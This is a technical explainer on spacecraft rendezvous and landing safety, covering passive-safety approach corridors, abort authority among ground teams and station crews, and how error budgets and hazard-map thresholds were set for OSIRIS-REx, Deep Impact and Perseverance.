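Small errors in speed matter a great deal over a day. As after the ATV's backward burn, a ship flying slightly too slowly gains on the station:

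distance gained = 3 × speed error × time

HTV waited 5 km behind the station before starting its final approach. If it had drifted from there with a velocity error of 1 cm per second, it could have moved 2.6 km closer in 24 hours, ending up 2.4 km behind the station and just outside the ellipsoid.

The size of the ellipsoid was a compromise. According to Lane, a larger one gives more safety margin but causes problems with the ships' radio range and the distances at which they switch sensors. With a smaller one, a slight change in the analysis could turn a safe approach into an unsafe one.

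Corridors also limit how much engineers have to analyse. They check only the paths inside a corridor, so a ship that strays outside may be in no danger, but nobody has shown that it is safe. HTV flew the same path over the last stretch on every mission, so its engineers could reuse the analysis.

### Why some ships approach from below

HTV flew to a point 500 m below the station and then climbed straight up. A spacecraft hovering there moves too slowly for a circular orbit at that height, so it starts to sink as soon as its thrusters stop. The equations for motion near an orbiting object show that it would drop as far as 3.5 km below the station and be 19 km ahead of it after one orbit.

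A climbing ship has some upward speed to lose first. If it is a distance *d* below the station and rising at speed *v* when its thrusters stop, its distance below the station after a time *t* is:

distance below = d × (4 − 3 cos(nt)) − (v ÷ n) × sin(nt)

The ship never reaches the station's height if its climb speed *v* is less than √7 × *n* × *d*, where *d* is its distance from the station and *n* is 2π divided by the station's orbital period of about 92 minutes. This limit is about 3 mm per second for every metre of distance, which gives 75 cm per second at 250 m, 9 cm per second at 30 m and 3 cm per second at 10 m. These figures treat the station as a point, so the real limits are lower. A ship climbing at 10 cm per second would fall back harmlessly from 250 m, but from 30 m it could coast up into the station.

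The ATV approached from behind, where this effect gave it much less protection. At 12 m it was closing at just under 7 cm per second. If its thrusters had stopped, it would have covered the distance in about three minutes while rising only about 2 m, and would probably have hit the station. Any docking ship must fly a collision course at the end, so it cannot be passively safe during that final stretch.

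The same drift makes it difficult to hold position above or below the station. JAXA, Japan's space agency, has studied automatic docking of a later HTV-X at a port on the station's upper side. Its engineers found that if the ship waited above the station and corrected its position with separate burns based on satellite navigation, it would drift out of range of its lidar. It would drift less if it started 300 m away along the station's line of flight, but a small error in height there might carry it into the keep-out sphere.

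### HTV's approach, step by step

| Position | What happened there |
|---|---|
| About 100 km behind | Control centres in Tsukuba and Houston began joint operations |
| 5 km behind | HTV waited, then left at a scheduled time |
| 500 m below | HTV switched from satellite navigation to a laser sensor aimed at reflectors on the station |
| 250 m below | HTV held and turned about its vertical axis |
| 30 m below | The crew monitored HTV's approach to this point |
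| 10 m below | HTV stopped, and the crew prepared to catch it |

HTV's software calculated the size and time of each burn but could not carry it out without a "Go" command from the ground. Controllers in Tsukuba first compared the software's calculation with their own plan. Houston separately worked out where the burn would take the ship. The two teams then spoke and made their decisions, and both checked the new path after the burn.

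If HTV did not receive the Go, it did not make the burn. Skipping the burn was safe far from the station, because the designers had chosen each stretch of the approach so that a drifting ship would stay clear. At the 250 m hold, however, HTV had to keep thrusting to hold its position, so it could not wait indefinitely.

A radio in Japan's Kibo module sent HTV both the station's satellite navigation data and the crew's commands. If that link had failed beyond 500 m, HTV would have lost both. Closer in, HTV could still have found its position with its laser sensor, which needed only the reflectors, but the crew could not have ordered it to stop. Tsukuba had a separate link to HTV through a relay satellite. If that had failed too, HTV would have depended on its automatic abort, which, according to *Rendezvous Technique of HTV and Evaluation of On-orbit Results*, had to work even after a catastrophic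 failure.

The first Dragon followed a similar pattern, with holds at 250 m, 30 m and 10 m (Spaceflight Now, *Dragon rendezvous profile*). At 250 m, the crew tested that they could command Dragon to hold or abort. Such tests had to take place during the mission because, as Lane recounts, the station programme had decided in about 1996 to let new ships go to the station on their first flight. Cygnus practised an abort and a period with its engines off during its first two days in orbit (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, *Cygnus Rendezvous Delayed 48 Hours*, 2013). NASA required both before it would let the crew capture the ship.

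### Two failures, including human ones

Like the ATV, the HTV had to keep operating after one failure and remain safe after two. Shirasaka, Hotta and Kambara (2011) explain in *Proposal of Highly Safe Guidance Navigation and Control system by Layered FDIR* that the rule also covered operator mistakes, so no combination of two failures or mistaken commands could be allowed to cause a disaster. If the main computer failed, a separate abort computer could fly the HTV away, using its own electronics to control a third set of thrusters.

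HTV's software checked for faults at several levels. It first checked individual instruments for faults, such as a gyroscope reading that jumped or froze. It then compared instruments with one another and looked for signs that the whole spacecraft was turning or accelerating wrongly. Finally, it checked whether the spacecraft's path would lead to a collision.

Checks on single instruments are fast, so the ship can switch to a spare and continue, but they catch only faults that engineers anticipated. The path check can catch almost anything, including a propellant leak too slow to produce a noticeable acceleration, but only after the fault has begun to move the ship off course. It also needs correct navigation data. In a ground test, the path check caught a simulated thruster fault that all the earlier checks had missed.

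NASA later became less rigid about how many failures a ship must withstand. The *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017), which covers ships carrying astronauts, requires protection against at least one failure that could cause a disaster and leaves the exact number to a risk analysis. It warns that adding backups can make a system less safe, because they add complexity and weight and use power. This change is sensible because identical backups can share a fault.

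### Who can stop an approach

Each ship has its own control centre: Moscow for Progress, Toulouse for the ATV, Tsukuba for HTV, Hawthorne in California for Dragon and Dulles in Virginia for Cygnus. Shull and Peek write in *NASA Mission Operations Directorate Preparations for the COTS Visiting Vehicles* that authority over Dragon and Cygnus passes to Houston on the day of arrival. The companies still send the commands, but Houston gives the Go for each major step after both sides agree that the ship has met the conditions. During final approach and capture, the crew has "the ultimate say".

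The table shows the usual arrangement for ships other than Progress.

| Stage | Ship | Its control centre | Houston | Station crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rendezvous | Can abort automatically | Decides and commands | Supports | Not yet involved |
| Joint operations | Can abort automatically | Can stop or abort | Can refuse to proceed | Could abort the ATV once its radio link was working, at 40 to 50 km |
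| Final approach | Can abort automatically | Can stop or abort | Can refuse to proceed | Can stop or abort |

Moscow controls Progress's approach. According to Lane, the NASA controllers who independently calculate other ships' burns do not do so for Progress or Soyuz. Cosmonauts on the station can also take over from Progress's autopilot and steer it by remote control, so they can rescue an approach as well as end it. Remote control has its own risks, though, and in June 1997 a Progress being steered from the Mir space station crashed into the station during a docking test.

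Astronauts could not steer the ATV. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands they could send: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. At about 250 m, the astronauts began actively checking the ship on video. They had to authorize the last few metres of the approach before Toulouse sent the command to continue.

If something went wrong while the ATV was more than 20 m from the station, the crew's main task was to report it to the ground. Within 20 m, they could send the ESCAPE command themselves if the ATV left its corridor or its safety system had a problem. At 7 cm per second, the ATV would take nearly five minutes to cover 20 m, but less than half a minute to cover the last 2 m. The rule therefore left the decision to ground controllers, who had the most data, while there was time to consult them.

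HOLD was the mildest command, suited to cases where the ship was working properly and the crew only needed time. It relied on the main computer, so it might do nothing if that computer was faulty. ABORT, which used the independent monitor's equipment, was meant for that case.

### The last safe moment

A docking spacecraft's own computer controls it until contact. The crew can order it away at any point, but the order becomes less useful as the distance shrinks, because the spacecraft has to stop before it can retreat. After contact, an ordinary abort burn could be dangerous, as with the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV).

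A spacecraft approaching the station's robotic arm stops before contact. It can hold at 10 m while people check its position and speed, and they can still send it away. An astronaut then uses the arm to cover the remaining distance, so a person makes the final decision to make contact.

Before the arm closes, the crew has to switch off the ship's thrusters. Otherwise the ship would sense the arm pulling it and fire to resist, which could damage the arm or push the ship into the station. For HTV, the crew therefore sent a "free drift" command, which stopped all control of position and orientation. The ship then could not hold, retreat or depart until a command restored control. The crew would also have had to move the arm clear before the ship could leave safely.

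Free drift is less dangerous than it may seem if the ship is almost still. From 10 m below the station, a motionless ship would sink about 7 cm in the first minute. If it were rising at 5 mm per second, it would climb about 30 cm and then start to sink. But if the ship were turning, its grapple fixture, the handle that the arm grips, could move out of reach.

A push from the arm could be more serious, because at that distance a ship moving upward at only 3 cm per second can reach the station. The same risk exists at departure, since the arm releases the ship while the ship's thrusters are still off. NASA reports that when HTV-3 left in 2012, its grapple fixture stuck to the arm and the ship drifted towards the station, leading to an unexpected automatic abort.

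### What human abort commands add, and what they cost

The best argument for giving people an abort command is that they may notice something the spacecraft's sensors missed. For Dragon and Cygnus, NASA gave the crew a display that overlaid the spacecraft's data and corridor lines on live video. If the spacecraft miscalculated its position, some of the numbers might be wrong, but the video would still show where it was. Lane lists crew monitoring and a second source of distance and speed measurements among the most debated requirements for visiting spacecraft.

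Station crews had only a few measurements from the ATV, mostly of its position, while controllers in Toulouse could examine many more of its systems. The flight director could therefore stop an approach that looked good to the crew. NASA wanted crews to be able to control supply ships as well as monitor them. SpaceRef's *Alternate Access To Station (AAS) Performance Requirements Document International Space Station* (2004) reproduces NASA requirements from 2002 that the crew be able to command a supply ship's guidance system when it was near the station.

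Human approval takes time. HTV's teams had to compare calculations and speak to each other before every burn, and a disagreement could use up propellant at a hold point or make the ship miss its slot in the crew's schedule. The delay matters little far from the station, where the ship can drift safely, but in the last metres, waiting for everyone to agree on an abort could cause the collision the abort was meant to prevent.

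Commands can also conflict. For example, controllers in Toulouse might want the ship to hold while they study a fault, just as the crew sees it leave the corridor and orders it away. Flight rules written before the mission settle who has authority in such cases. The safest arrangement requires all parties to agree before the approach continues but lets any one of them order an abort.

However, every extra party that can abort an approach can also stop a good one. If the ship, its control centre, Houston and the crew each wrongly aborted one approach in 200, and their mistakes were independent, about 2 per cent of good approaches would fail, twice the total failure rate that ESA allowed for ATV dockings.

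A mistaken abort does much less harm if the spacecraft can try again. HTV's rules required that no single operator mistake end the mission, so either the controls had to make an accidental abort difficult or the spacecraft had to be able to return for another attempt. NASA requires spacecraft carrying astronauts to be able to make a second docking attempt 90 minutes after the first, when the lighting and some of the radio coverage repeat, and a third after 24 hours. If the third attempt fails, the crew must return to Earth.

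## How error budgets and simulations set the limits

The abort and targeting rules all contain numbers chosen before flight, such as the ATV's 4° corridor or the size of the circle Deep Impact's software drew around each possible target. Engineers usually start from a requirement on the whole mission, such as collecting 60 g of asteroid material. They divide the permitted error or chance of failure among the things that could go wrong, and call the result an error budget. Then they simulate the event to check that the spacecraft stays within that budget.

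### The first budget for Bennu

*OSIRIS-REx Touch-And-Go (TAG) Navigation Performance* (Berry, Antreasian and colleagues, 2015) describes the mission's error budget before launch. The mission had to achieve a set probability of collecting 60 g in a single attempt. As its share of that requirement, the navigation team had to bring the spacecraft within 25 m of the chosen point in 98.3 per cent of attempts. If errors are equally large in both directions along the ground, a circle containing 98.3 per cent of attempts has a radius of about 2.85 standard deviations, so the standard deviation in each direction could be at most 8.8 m.

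The mechanics of contact set other limits. The spacecraft might tip too far if it descended faster than 12 cm per second, and at less than 8 cm per second the sampler might not touch the ground for long enough. The team therefore aimed for a descent speed of 10 cm per second, plus or minus 2 cm per second.

The sampler disc was on a hinge that let it tilt by 15° to lie flat on the ground. The team allotted 14° to the slope of the ground, 3° to errors in controlling the spacecraft's orientation, and 4.4° to arriving early or late, since Bennu's rotation would have turned the site. These add up to 21.4°, but independent errors are rarely all at their worst together. Engineers therefore combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

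√(14² + 3² + 4.4²) = 14.98°

Bennu rotates once in about 4.3 hours, so the 4.4° limit let the spacecraft arrive up to about three minutes early or late. In the simulations, a larger timing error counted as an abort.

The team simulated the descent for 18 combinations of three latitudes, three gravity strengths and two degrees of surface roughness. The largest position error was 21.7 m, so every combination met the 25 m requirement. The predicted abort rate was below 2.2 per cent in most cases, but reached 4.8 per cent for a site near the pole with weak gravity and a rough surface. When the team assumed better knowledge of the small forces on the spacecraft, the worst rate fell to 0.5 per cent.

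### When no site was large enough

Bennu had no clear area with a radius of 25 m, and none of the 18 combinations tested whether it did. In 2020 Berry and colleagues wrote that the largest clear sites were no more than 8 m in radius, and Burns and Lauretta later gave 4 m. The available area was therefore between a tenth and a fortieth of what the designers had planned for.

The team first replaced its cautious error estimates with figures based on how the spacecraft had performed. All figures in the table are 3σ.

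| Source of error | Before launch | Using flight experience |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the orbit when leaving it | 52.6 m | 20.6 m |
| Size of the burn to leave orbit (proportional part) | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Onboard position estimate at Checkpoint | 3.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Point of contact | 17–20 m | 8.1 m at Nightingale, 5.7 m at the backup site, Osprey |

Much of the improvement came from better models of very small forces, such as the pressure from sunlight and from heat given off by the spacecraft and the asteroid. The 2015 simulations had allowed for unexplained accelerations of 3 nanometres per second squared. Ignoring gravity, a steady acceleration of that size would move the spacecraft 11 m in the 24 hours between the last navigation image and the burn to leave orbit. In flight, the navigators modelled accelerations down to 0.1 nanometres per second squared, which would move it less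 than 40 cm in the same time.

Part of the improvement came from assuming that every thruster worked, whereas the original figures for burn errors had allowed for a failed thruster. The team planned to recalculate if a thruster failed before the attempt. That was reasonable, but the predicted accuracy no longer covered a thruster failing during the descent itself.

Even the reduced error was too large for the clear ground at Nightingale, so the team also replaced the required maximum distance from the target with a maximum probability of unsafe contact. The hazard-map check, which engineers added in a software patch, let the spacecraft apply the new requirement during descent.

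### From the risk for a site to a threshold

The new requirement allowed at most a 1 per cent chance of unsafe contact, and Berry and colleagues designed for 0.5 per cent to leave a margin. Both figures apply to the site as a whole. They give the chance, judged before the descent starts, that the spacecraft will touch unsafe ground, allowing for everywhere its steering errors might carry it.

The onboard software applied its threshold to a single predicted contact when the spacecraft was 5 m above the ground. This threshold could be set much higher than 0.5 per cent because most descents never come near a hazard.

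The team divided the hazard map into small facets. For each facet, they calculated the chance that the spacecraft would come down there and determined whether the software would wave off if it predicted contact there. The map's colours show the results.

| Colour | Ground | Response if contact is predicted there | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Possible hazard | Wave-off | Wave-off |
| Yellow | Clear, but close to a hazard | Wave-off | Wave-off |
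| Green | Clear | Contact | Success |
| Pink | Hazard too small to trigger a wave-off | Contact | Unsafe contact |

Adding up the chances for each outcome gives the probability of success:

P(success) = 1 − P(wave-off) − P(unsafe contact)

Lowering the threshold turns some green facets yellow and some pink ones red. Engineers can therefore adjust the threshold until the total chance of unsafe contact is 0.5 per cent. The threshold that gives this total varies between sites because their hazards differ in size and position. Nightingale has a wave-off chance below 8 per cent and an unsafe-contact chance of 0.5 per cent, so its probability of success is above 91.5 per cent.

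An invented, simplified site shows how much the two numbers can differ. Suppose all the ground beyond a straight line 4 m from the target is unsafe. Perpendicular to that line, the steering error has a standard deviation of 2.7 m, and the onboard prediction error has one of 0.42 m. Both values are a third of the 3σ estimates for Nightingale.

| Threshold for one predicted contact | Chance of wave-off | Chance of unsafe contact | Chance of success |
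|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| 50% | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.07% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 0.006% | 86% |

In this example, a site total of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a threshold of about 30 per cent. Nightingale's real hazards had irregular outlines, so its threshold would have been different. Burns and Lauretta call 0.5 per cent the threshold in their caption to the hazard maps, but Berry and colleagues describe it more precisely as the total for the site. Using 0.5 per cent as the threshold for each prediction would nearly double the wave-offs in this example.

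In the example, the chance of success is highest with no check at all, because the success formula counts a wave-off as just as bad as damaging the spacecraft. A team that only maximized the chance of success would never wave off. The separate limit on unsafe contact prevents this.

"Success" here also means only a safe touch. Burns and Lauretta report that a wave-off was about ten times less likely at Osprey than at Nightingale, which would put Osprey's probability of success at nearly 99 per cent. But Nightingale had more fine material. Even counting a wave-off as a failure, Nightingale would be the better choice if a safe touch there was at least 8 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to collect enough than one at Osprey. The team judged that Nightingale's material gave it a substantial advantage, but this estimate depended on assumptions about the soil that nobody could check from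 orbit.

### What an abort costs

Decision theory offers a more general way to set a threshold, though it is not the method that the OSIRIS-REx team documented. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will damage the spacecraft, *D* the cost of that damage, and *A* the cost of aborting, with both costs measured against a safe and successful contact. Aborting is worthwhile when

p × D > A

so the threshold is A ÷ D.

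Suppose a sample is worth 100 units and the spacecraft's later work is worth 25. Damage would lose both, so *D* is 125. If the spacecraft can try again, an abort uses up perhaps 5 units' worth of time and propellant. There might also be a 10 per cent chance that the later attempt fails to collect a sample, which adds 10 units. *A* is then 15 and the threshold is 12 per cent.

If there is no second attempt, an abort loses the whole sample, so *A* rises to 100 and the threshold to 80 per cent. If the spacecraft also has no later work to do, *A* and *D* are equal and aborting is never worthwhile. Deep Impact's impactor was in this situation.

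OSIRIS-REx could make up to three attempts. By this argument, raising the threshold after each one would have been sensible, because an abort is a greater loss when fewer attempts remain. An abort at Nightingale was also more harmful because thruster exhaust could spoil the site.

The cost argument and a fixed limit on risk can give different thresholds. In the simplified site above, a threshold of 30 per cent meets the 0.5 per cent limit, while the cost argument gives 12 per cent if a second attempt is possible and 80 per cent if it is not. A threshold of 80 per cent would raise the total chance of unsafe contact to about 2 per cent, which breaks the 1 per cent requirement. A team could use whichever threshold is lower.

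The main objection to calculating the threshold from the value of each outcome is that someone has to choose the values. Scientists and engineers might disagree about how much a damaged spacecraft matters compared with a lost sample, and doubling *D* halves the threshold. A limit of 1 per cent also reflects a judgement about what is acceptable, but people can agree on it without agreeing on a value for every outcome. At the space station, where a collision could kill the crew, *D* is so large that almost any real risk of collision justifies an abort.

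### Deep Impact's simulated comets

Because nobody knew the comet's shape, Deep Impact's engineers tested the software on several shapes meant to cover the possibilities. One group was based on Halley's comet and had a fairly smooth surface. Another was based on comet Borrelly, which has two lobes that cast long shadows. A third came from a theory of how comets form and had hills up to half as high as they were wide.

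Mastrodemos and colleagues compared scene analysis, which searched the image for a sunlit site, with simply aiming at the centre of brightness.

| Simulated nucleus | Sunlit impacts with scene analysis | Approximate runs | Sunlit impacts aiming at centre of brightness | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halley-like | 99.98% | 9,000 | 99.8% | 1,500 |
| Borrelly-like, worst case | 99.88–99.98% | 100,000 | 90.75% | 9,000 |
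| Very rugged | 97.28% | 9,000 | 65% | 700 |

Scene analysis made little difference for a smooth nucleus, where the percentages correspond to about three dark impacts in 1,500 runs without it and two in 9,000 with it. The benefit was clear for the rugged nucleus, where the 65 per cent figure, based on 700 runs, is uncertain by only about 3.5 percentage points either way. Scene analysis also reduced complete misses of the worst Borrelly-like nucleus from 2.75 per cent to at most 0.05 per cent.

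The figure of 9,000 is probably rounded from 8,928, the number of combinations the team got by using 124 directions for the comet's axis and 72 starting orientations for each. The percentages are therefore close to the share of possible orientations in which the impactor would succeed. They equal its real chance of success only if every orientation was equally likely and the comet resembled the model.

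The simulations also helped set the brightness cutoff, the level below which the software discarded pixels as dust. In one example with a Halley-like nucleus, a cutoff at 50 per cent of peak brightness led to a miss in 0.2 per cent of runs. A cutoff of 35 per cent replaced those misses with dark impacts, also in 0.2 per cent of runs. The lower cutoff was better because a dark impact would still make a crater, while a miss would lose the experiment.

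A still lower cutoff would keep more of the nucleus but might also let in bright dust. The team planned to set the final cutoff during the approach, using pictures taken between 60 and 10 days before impact.

A larger comet is easier to hit, but the aim is less accurate. Its centre of brightness moves farther as the nucleus rotates, which increases the navigation error.

### Mapping hazards at Jezero

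Perseverance's engineers could assess the actual ground rather than a range of invented shapes. According to Zheng and colleagues, the engineers "identified or inferred" hazards, including dunes the rover could not have escaped, from orbital images.

This work builds on a terrain model and a matching mosaic of images from HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on a NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars. The US Geological Survey supplied both and describes them in *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation HiRISE DTM Mosaic* (2020). A terrain model gives the height of the ground at each point, so engineers can calculate slopes from it. For example, a rise of 3 m over a distance of 10 m is a slope of about 17°.

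Rocks too small to see clearly from orbit are harder to assess. A common method is to count the large rocks in an area and estimate the number of smaller ones from the usual distribution of rock sizes. The area's hazard value is then a probability rather than an observation.

To compare different kinds of hazard, engineers need a common scale, such as the chance that each would ruin a landing. If a patch has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous rock and, independently, a 0.5 per cent chance of too steep a slope, its combined risk is about 1.5 per cent. JPL's published *Jezero's Hazard Map* (2021) is simpler to read, with hazards in red and safer areas in blue and green.

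Johnson's diagram of the landing system shows the hazard map and a set of safe target points separately. The distinction matters because a good target also needs safe ground around it. A good measure of a target's risk is the average over the places where the vehicle might come down:

risk of target = sum over all patches of (chance of landing on the patch × hazard of the patch)

OSIRIS-REx made a similar calculation on board. With stored targets, engineers can make the calculation on Earth before launch, but they have to assume a landing error.

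The requirement for that error was 60 m. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* divides it among three sources:

- Targeting error covers mistakes in the chosen target's position, including errors in the stored map, in matching pictures to it, and in passing the resulting position to the main navigation software.
- Knowledge error is the growth in position error between that update and touchdown.
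- Control error is the distance by which the vehicle strays from the path it is trying to follow.

The total limit is 60 m, and the vision system's own limit is 40 m. If the errors are independent and the limits are comparable, the rest of the system can have a combined error of √(60² − 40²), or about 45 m. If the errors could all push the vehicle in the same direction, only 20 m would be left. Engineers therefore have to check whether errors share a cause before adding their squares.

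The team drew up the budget before launch from analysis, simulation and hardware tests. Even the prediction updated during the flight to Mars was well above the actual error, but predictions have to allow for wind, lighting and sensor errors that may not occur during a given landing.

### Errors outside the models

Mastrodemos and colleagues describe three levels of testing for Deep Impact. The simplest simulations reproduced the basic image processing and navigation. The next ran the flight code, and the most complete ran it with the system that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. Their published percentages come from the simplest level, so they indicate how well the method should work but would not reflect a programming error in the flight software.

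Engineers often allow for uncertainty by simulating larger errors than they expect. Deep Impact's team assumed burn errors 35 to 90 per cent above the expected values, depending on the size of the burn. This protects against underestimating a known error, but not against omitting one. The team's estimate for the second burn was far too low because it counted only errors in carrying out the first. The impactor stayed on course because it had plenty of spare propellant.

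OSIRIS-REx's known errors turned out smaller than predicted. It touched down within 1 m of its target at Nightingale, which would have happened only about once in 15 attempts if its steering error had been as large as predicted and equal in every direction. The surprises were the soft ground and the jammed sampler. The 2020 hazard maps also left out rocks that could damage the sampler on contact. Berry and colleagues planned to add them and warned that this might lower the probability of success.

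Safety margins can be too large. Getzandanner and colleagues point out that overestimating navigation performance can lead to missed observations, while too much caution makes operations needlessly complex. At Bennu, using the pre-launch error estimates would have made it much harder to justify any of the available sites.

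## Rehearsals, approvals and the last chance to change the rules

Someone had to accept these limits and the remaining risk before a spacecraft could fly with them, and OSIRIS-REx's leaders decided before launch who that would be. Burns and Lauretta, the mission's project manager and principal investigator, describe four key decision points: choosing the sample site, approving the descent, stowing the sample, and releasing the capsule at Earth.

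As principal investigator, Dante Lauretta was responsible for the mission's science, budget and schedule. He left the daily running of the mission to Rich Burns, who was also responsible for every decision about the spacecraft's safety. A choice that traded safety against science therefore involved both of them. The head of science at NASA headquarters also had to agree to the four key decisions. A Mission Planning Board of senior team members, partners and others with a stake in the mission studied the options and made recommendations.

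The leaders agreed on a rule almost as simple as an onboard one for releasing the capsule. They would release it if the spacecraft was able to do so and the predicted landing area lay within an agreed part of the Utah range. The capsule had to leave the spacecraft four hours before reaching the atmosphere. If it missed that moment, the spacecraft would carry it into an orbit that passed much closer to the Sun than the design allowed. When the managers made the decision, at about 2 a.m., they only had to check the latest predictions.

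The team could not use the rule for stowing the sample because it depended on a mass measurement they had cancelled when the sampler began to leak. Headquarters agreed to stow the sample anyway, without knowing exactly how much had escaped.

### Nightingale or Osprey

By May 2019 the team had found 50 areas of interest on Bennu, and by July it had narrowed them to four. It judged each site on how accurately the spacecraft could reach it, how safe it was, how likely a touch was to collect 60 g, and how interesting the material was. After the first close flights over all four, Nightingale and Osprey led. Nightingale was the most likely to yield enough material, while Osprey had the lowest chance of a wave-off. The team put that chance at just under 8 per cent for Nightingale and about a tenth of that for Osprey.

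The board was split, but the majority preferred Nightingale because it had more fine material, especially near the centre, where the spacecraft was most likely to touch. The majority accepted that a wave-off was more likely at this site.

The majority also had reason to fear a poor sample more than a wave-off. After a wave-off, the team would know that the sampler was empty. After a touch at Osprey, it might have had to judge whether it had collected 60 g by using photographs partly blocked by the sampler's mesh and a weighing method that nobody had tried on a real sample. If it guessed wrong, it could bring back too little or risk the spacecraft on an unnecessary second descent.

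The minority preferred Osprey, arguing that any touch would probably collect enough material, whatever the estimates for the two sites. Those estimates rested on assumptions about the soil that nobody could confirm from orbit. Without the estimates, Osprey had a clear advantage because the spacecraft was more likely to reach the surface there on the first attempt.

The disagreement was therefore largely about how far to trust the soil estimates. An example shows how much trust in them was needed to justify choosing Nightingale. In the example, the chances of touching the surface come from the wave-off estimates, but the chances of collecting enough material are invented.

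| | Nightingale | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of touching the surface | 92% | 99% |
| Chance that a touch collects enough, if the soil estimates are right | 85% | 65% |
| Chance of success at the first attempt | 78% | 64% |
| Chance that a touch collects enough, if the minority is right | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success at the first attempt | 83% | 89% |

Choosing Nightingale gains 14 percentage points if the soil estimates are right and loses 6 if the minority is right. With these numbers, Nightingale is the better choice for anyone who thinks the estimates are at least 31 per cent likely to be right.

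Lauretta and Burns both chose Nightingale, and headquarters agreed after a briefing on the case for each site. They think preparing for the briefing was probably as valuable as the agreement, because the data and reasoning went through several rounds of review.

The flight result fits the majority's view, since the spacecraft reached the surface at the first attempt and collected twice what it needed. But it doesn't show that the minority was wrong. The ground at Nightingale was so weak that the sampler sank nearly half a metre, and if the ground at Osprey was similar, a touch there might have collected enough too.

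*X Marks the Spot* (Enos, 2019) announced the choice of site on 12 December, but the exact target within it was still open. Heather Enos, the deputy principal investigator, told the science magazine Eos (2019) that the team could move the contact point by perhaps a metre once closer images showed where the finest material lay.

### The April and August rehearsals

The mission had planned to seek approval for the descent before its first rehearsal. The team would have set performance limits for each rehearsal in advance, and staying within them would have allowed the mission to proceed to sampling. But the switch from lidar to Natural Feature Tracking (NFT) required a new catalogue of surface features, and the team could not set reliable limits until it had seen how well the software used those features. It therefore moved the approval to after the first rehearsal.

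That rehearsal still needed its own approval. The team first held a full practice exercise and a formal readiness review, and adopted the recommendations of independent navigation experts who had examined NFT. The team also extended the rehearsal to include the Checkpoint burn and images taken afterwards, to test whether NFT could regain a good position estimate after the burn.

| | Checkpoint rehearsal, 14 April 2020 | Matchpoint rehearsal, 11 August 2020 |
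|---|---|---|
| Burns before backing away | Leaving orbit, Checkpoint | Leaving orbit, Checkpoint, Matchpoint |
| Lowest height | 60–75 m | About 40 m |
| Main new test | NFT's correction of the Checkpoint burn | Matching the ground's motion; using the hazard map |
| Predicted contact | 2.6 m from the target | On safe ground |

The lowest height reached in the April rehearsal is uncertain. NASA's *One Step Closer to Touching Asteroid Bennu*, published the day after the rehearsal, gives 75 m. Spaceflight Now's *OSIRIS-REx spacecraft carries out first of two rehearsals before sampling asteroid* (2020) gives 65 m, and Getzandanner and colleagues give roughly 60 m.

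The April result was close to what the team had expected. Before the rehearsal, the team had predicted that 98.3 per cent of descents would arrive within an ellipse reaching up to 6.3 m from the target. If errors were equal in every direction, about half of all descents would miss by more than 2.6 m. In the rehearsal, NFT's correction to the Checkpoint burn moved the spacecraft towards the target.

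In August the spacecraft made the Matchpoint burn at about 54 m, close to the planned 50 m (OSIRIS-REx mission, 2020). *Successful Second Rehearsal Puts OSIRIS-REx on Path to Asteroid Sample Collection* (Enos, 2020) reports that NFT tracked the path accurately after the burn. The spacecraft also took detailed new images of Nightingale's landmarks for use in the real descent.

The rehearsals gave the ground team practice watching a descent it could not control. The OSIRIS-REx mission's *NASA’s OSIRIS-REx Is One Rehearsal Away from Touching Asteroid Bennu* (2020) explains that only the low-gain antenna pointed towards Earth during the descent, sending 40 bits per second. At that rate, one uncompressed 8-bit image from the NFT camera would take nearly 12 days to arrive. The team could follow the spacecraft's basic condition, but even without the signal delay it could not have checked the images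 NFT was using in time.

### Whether to skip the second rehearsal

The team had planned to restart the spacecraft's processor after the April rehearsal, to put its memory into a known state that engineers could copy on their ground simulator. But the restart needed more people in the control room than pandemic rules allowed, so the team postponed it until late June, about when the second rehearsal was due. The spacecraft took four weeks to leave orbit, restart and return.

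The mission's leaders then had to decide how to use the next opportunity, in August. Some argued for going straight to sampling. The April rehearsal had gone well, and the second rehearsal would take the spacecraft most of the way down anyway. If something went wrong, the spacecraft could wave off.

Others replied that a wave-off might spoil the Nightingale site and force a move to Osprey. A rehearsal would stop much higher and provide more data before the sampling attempt, but it would delay sampling until October and carry its own risks. The leaders chose the rehearsal. Getzandanner and colleagues don't treat that choice as obvious, and they recommend that future missions weigh the value of each rehearsal.

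*OSIRIS-REx Asteroid Sample Collection Set for Oct. 20* (Mace, 2020) reports that NASA approved both dates on 19 May. The new schedule left two more weeks between the rehearsal and the sampling attempt so that the team could look for ways to improve the chances of success.

### What the rehearsals left untested

Neither rehearsal took NFT below 40 m, so the spacecraft would have to match much finer detail in the real descent. Mario, Miller and colleagues describe the development of the feature catalogue and note that the team had only limited images to test it with.

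The rehearsals only partly tested the wave-off. Both ended with a back-away burn, but those burns were planned. In August the software used the hazard map to assess the predicted contact, which it judged safe. The map had therefore never triggered a back-away burn. The rehearsals also gave no information about the strength of the ground or how a full sampler would behave.

The team also had to plan for its own last instructions failing to arrive. For most burns at Bennu, it sent up a preliminary version first and a corrected one shortly before the burn. About 36 hours passed between the last navigation image and the burn. A fault at a ground station or a failed software test could stop the correction from going up, so the team chose the spacecraft's response to each burn beforehand:

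- It could make the preliminary burn, which the team preferred if it was safe, even at some cost to later observations.
- It could skip the burn and stay on its current path.
- It could enter safe mode and burn towards the Sun. The team reserved this for cases where either of the other responses might lead to a collision, because it could delay the mission by up to eight weeks.

### Deep Impact's final meeting

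Deep Impact's team held its final meeting 30 hours before impact to choose the impactor's command set. Kubitschek describes three sets: one with normal camera exposure times, one that halved them for a bright comet, and one that doubled them for a dim comet. After watching the comet for weeks, scientists and navigators recommended the normal set, and the team agreed unanimously.

The comet was still about 1.1 million km away. One pixel of the flyby craft's sharpest camera covered about 2.2 km at that distance, so the nucleus was only a few pixels across. People at the meeting could judge the comet's brightness, but could not see its shape well enough to discuss where to strike.

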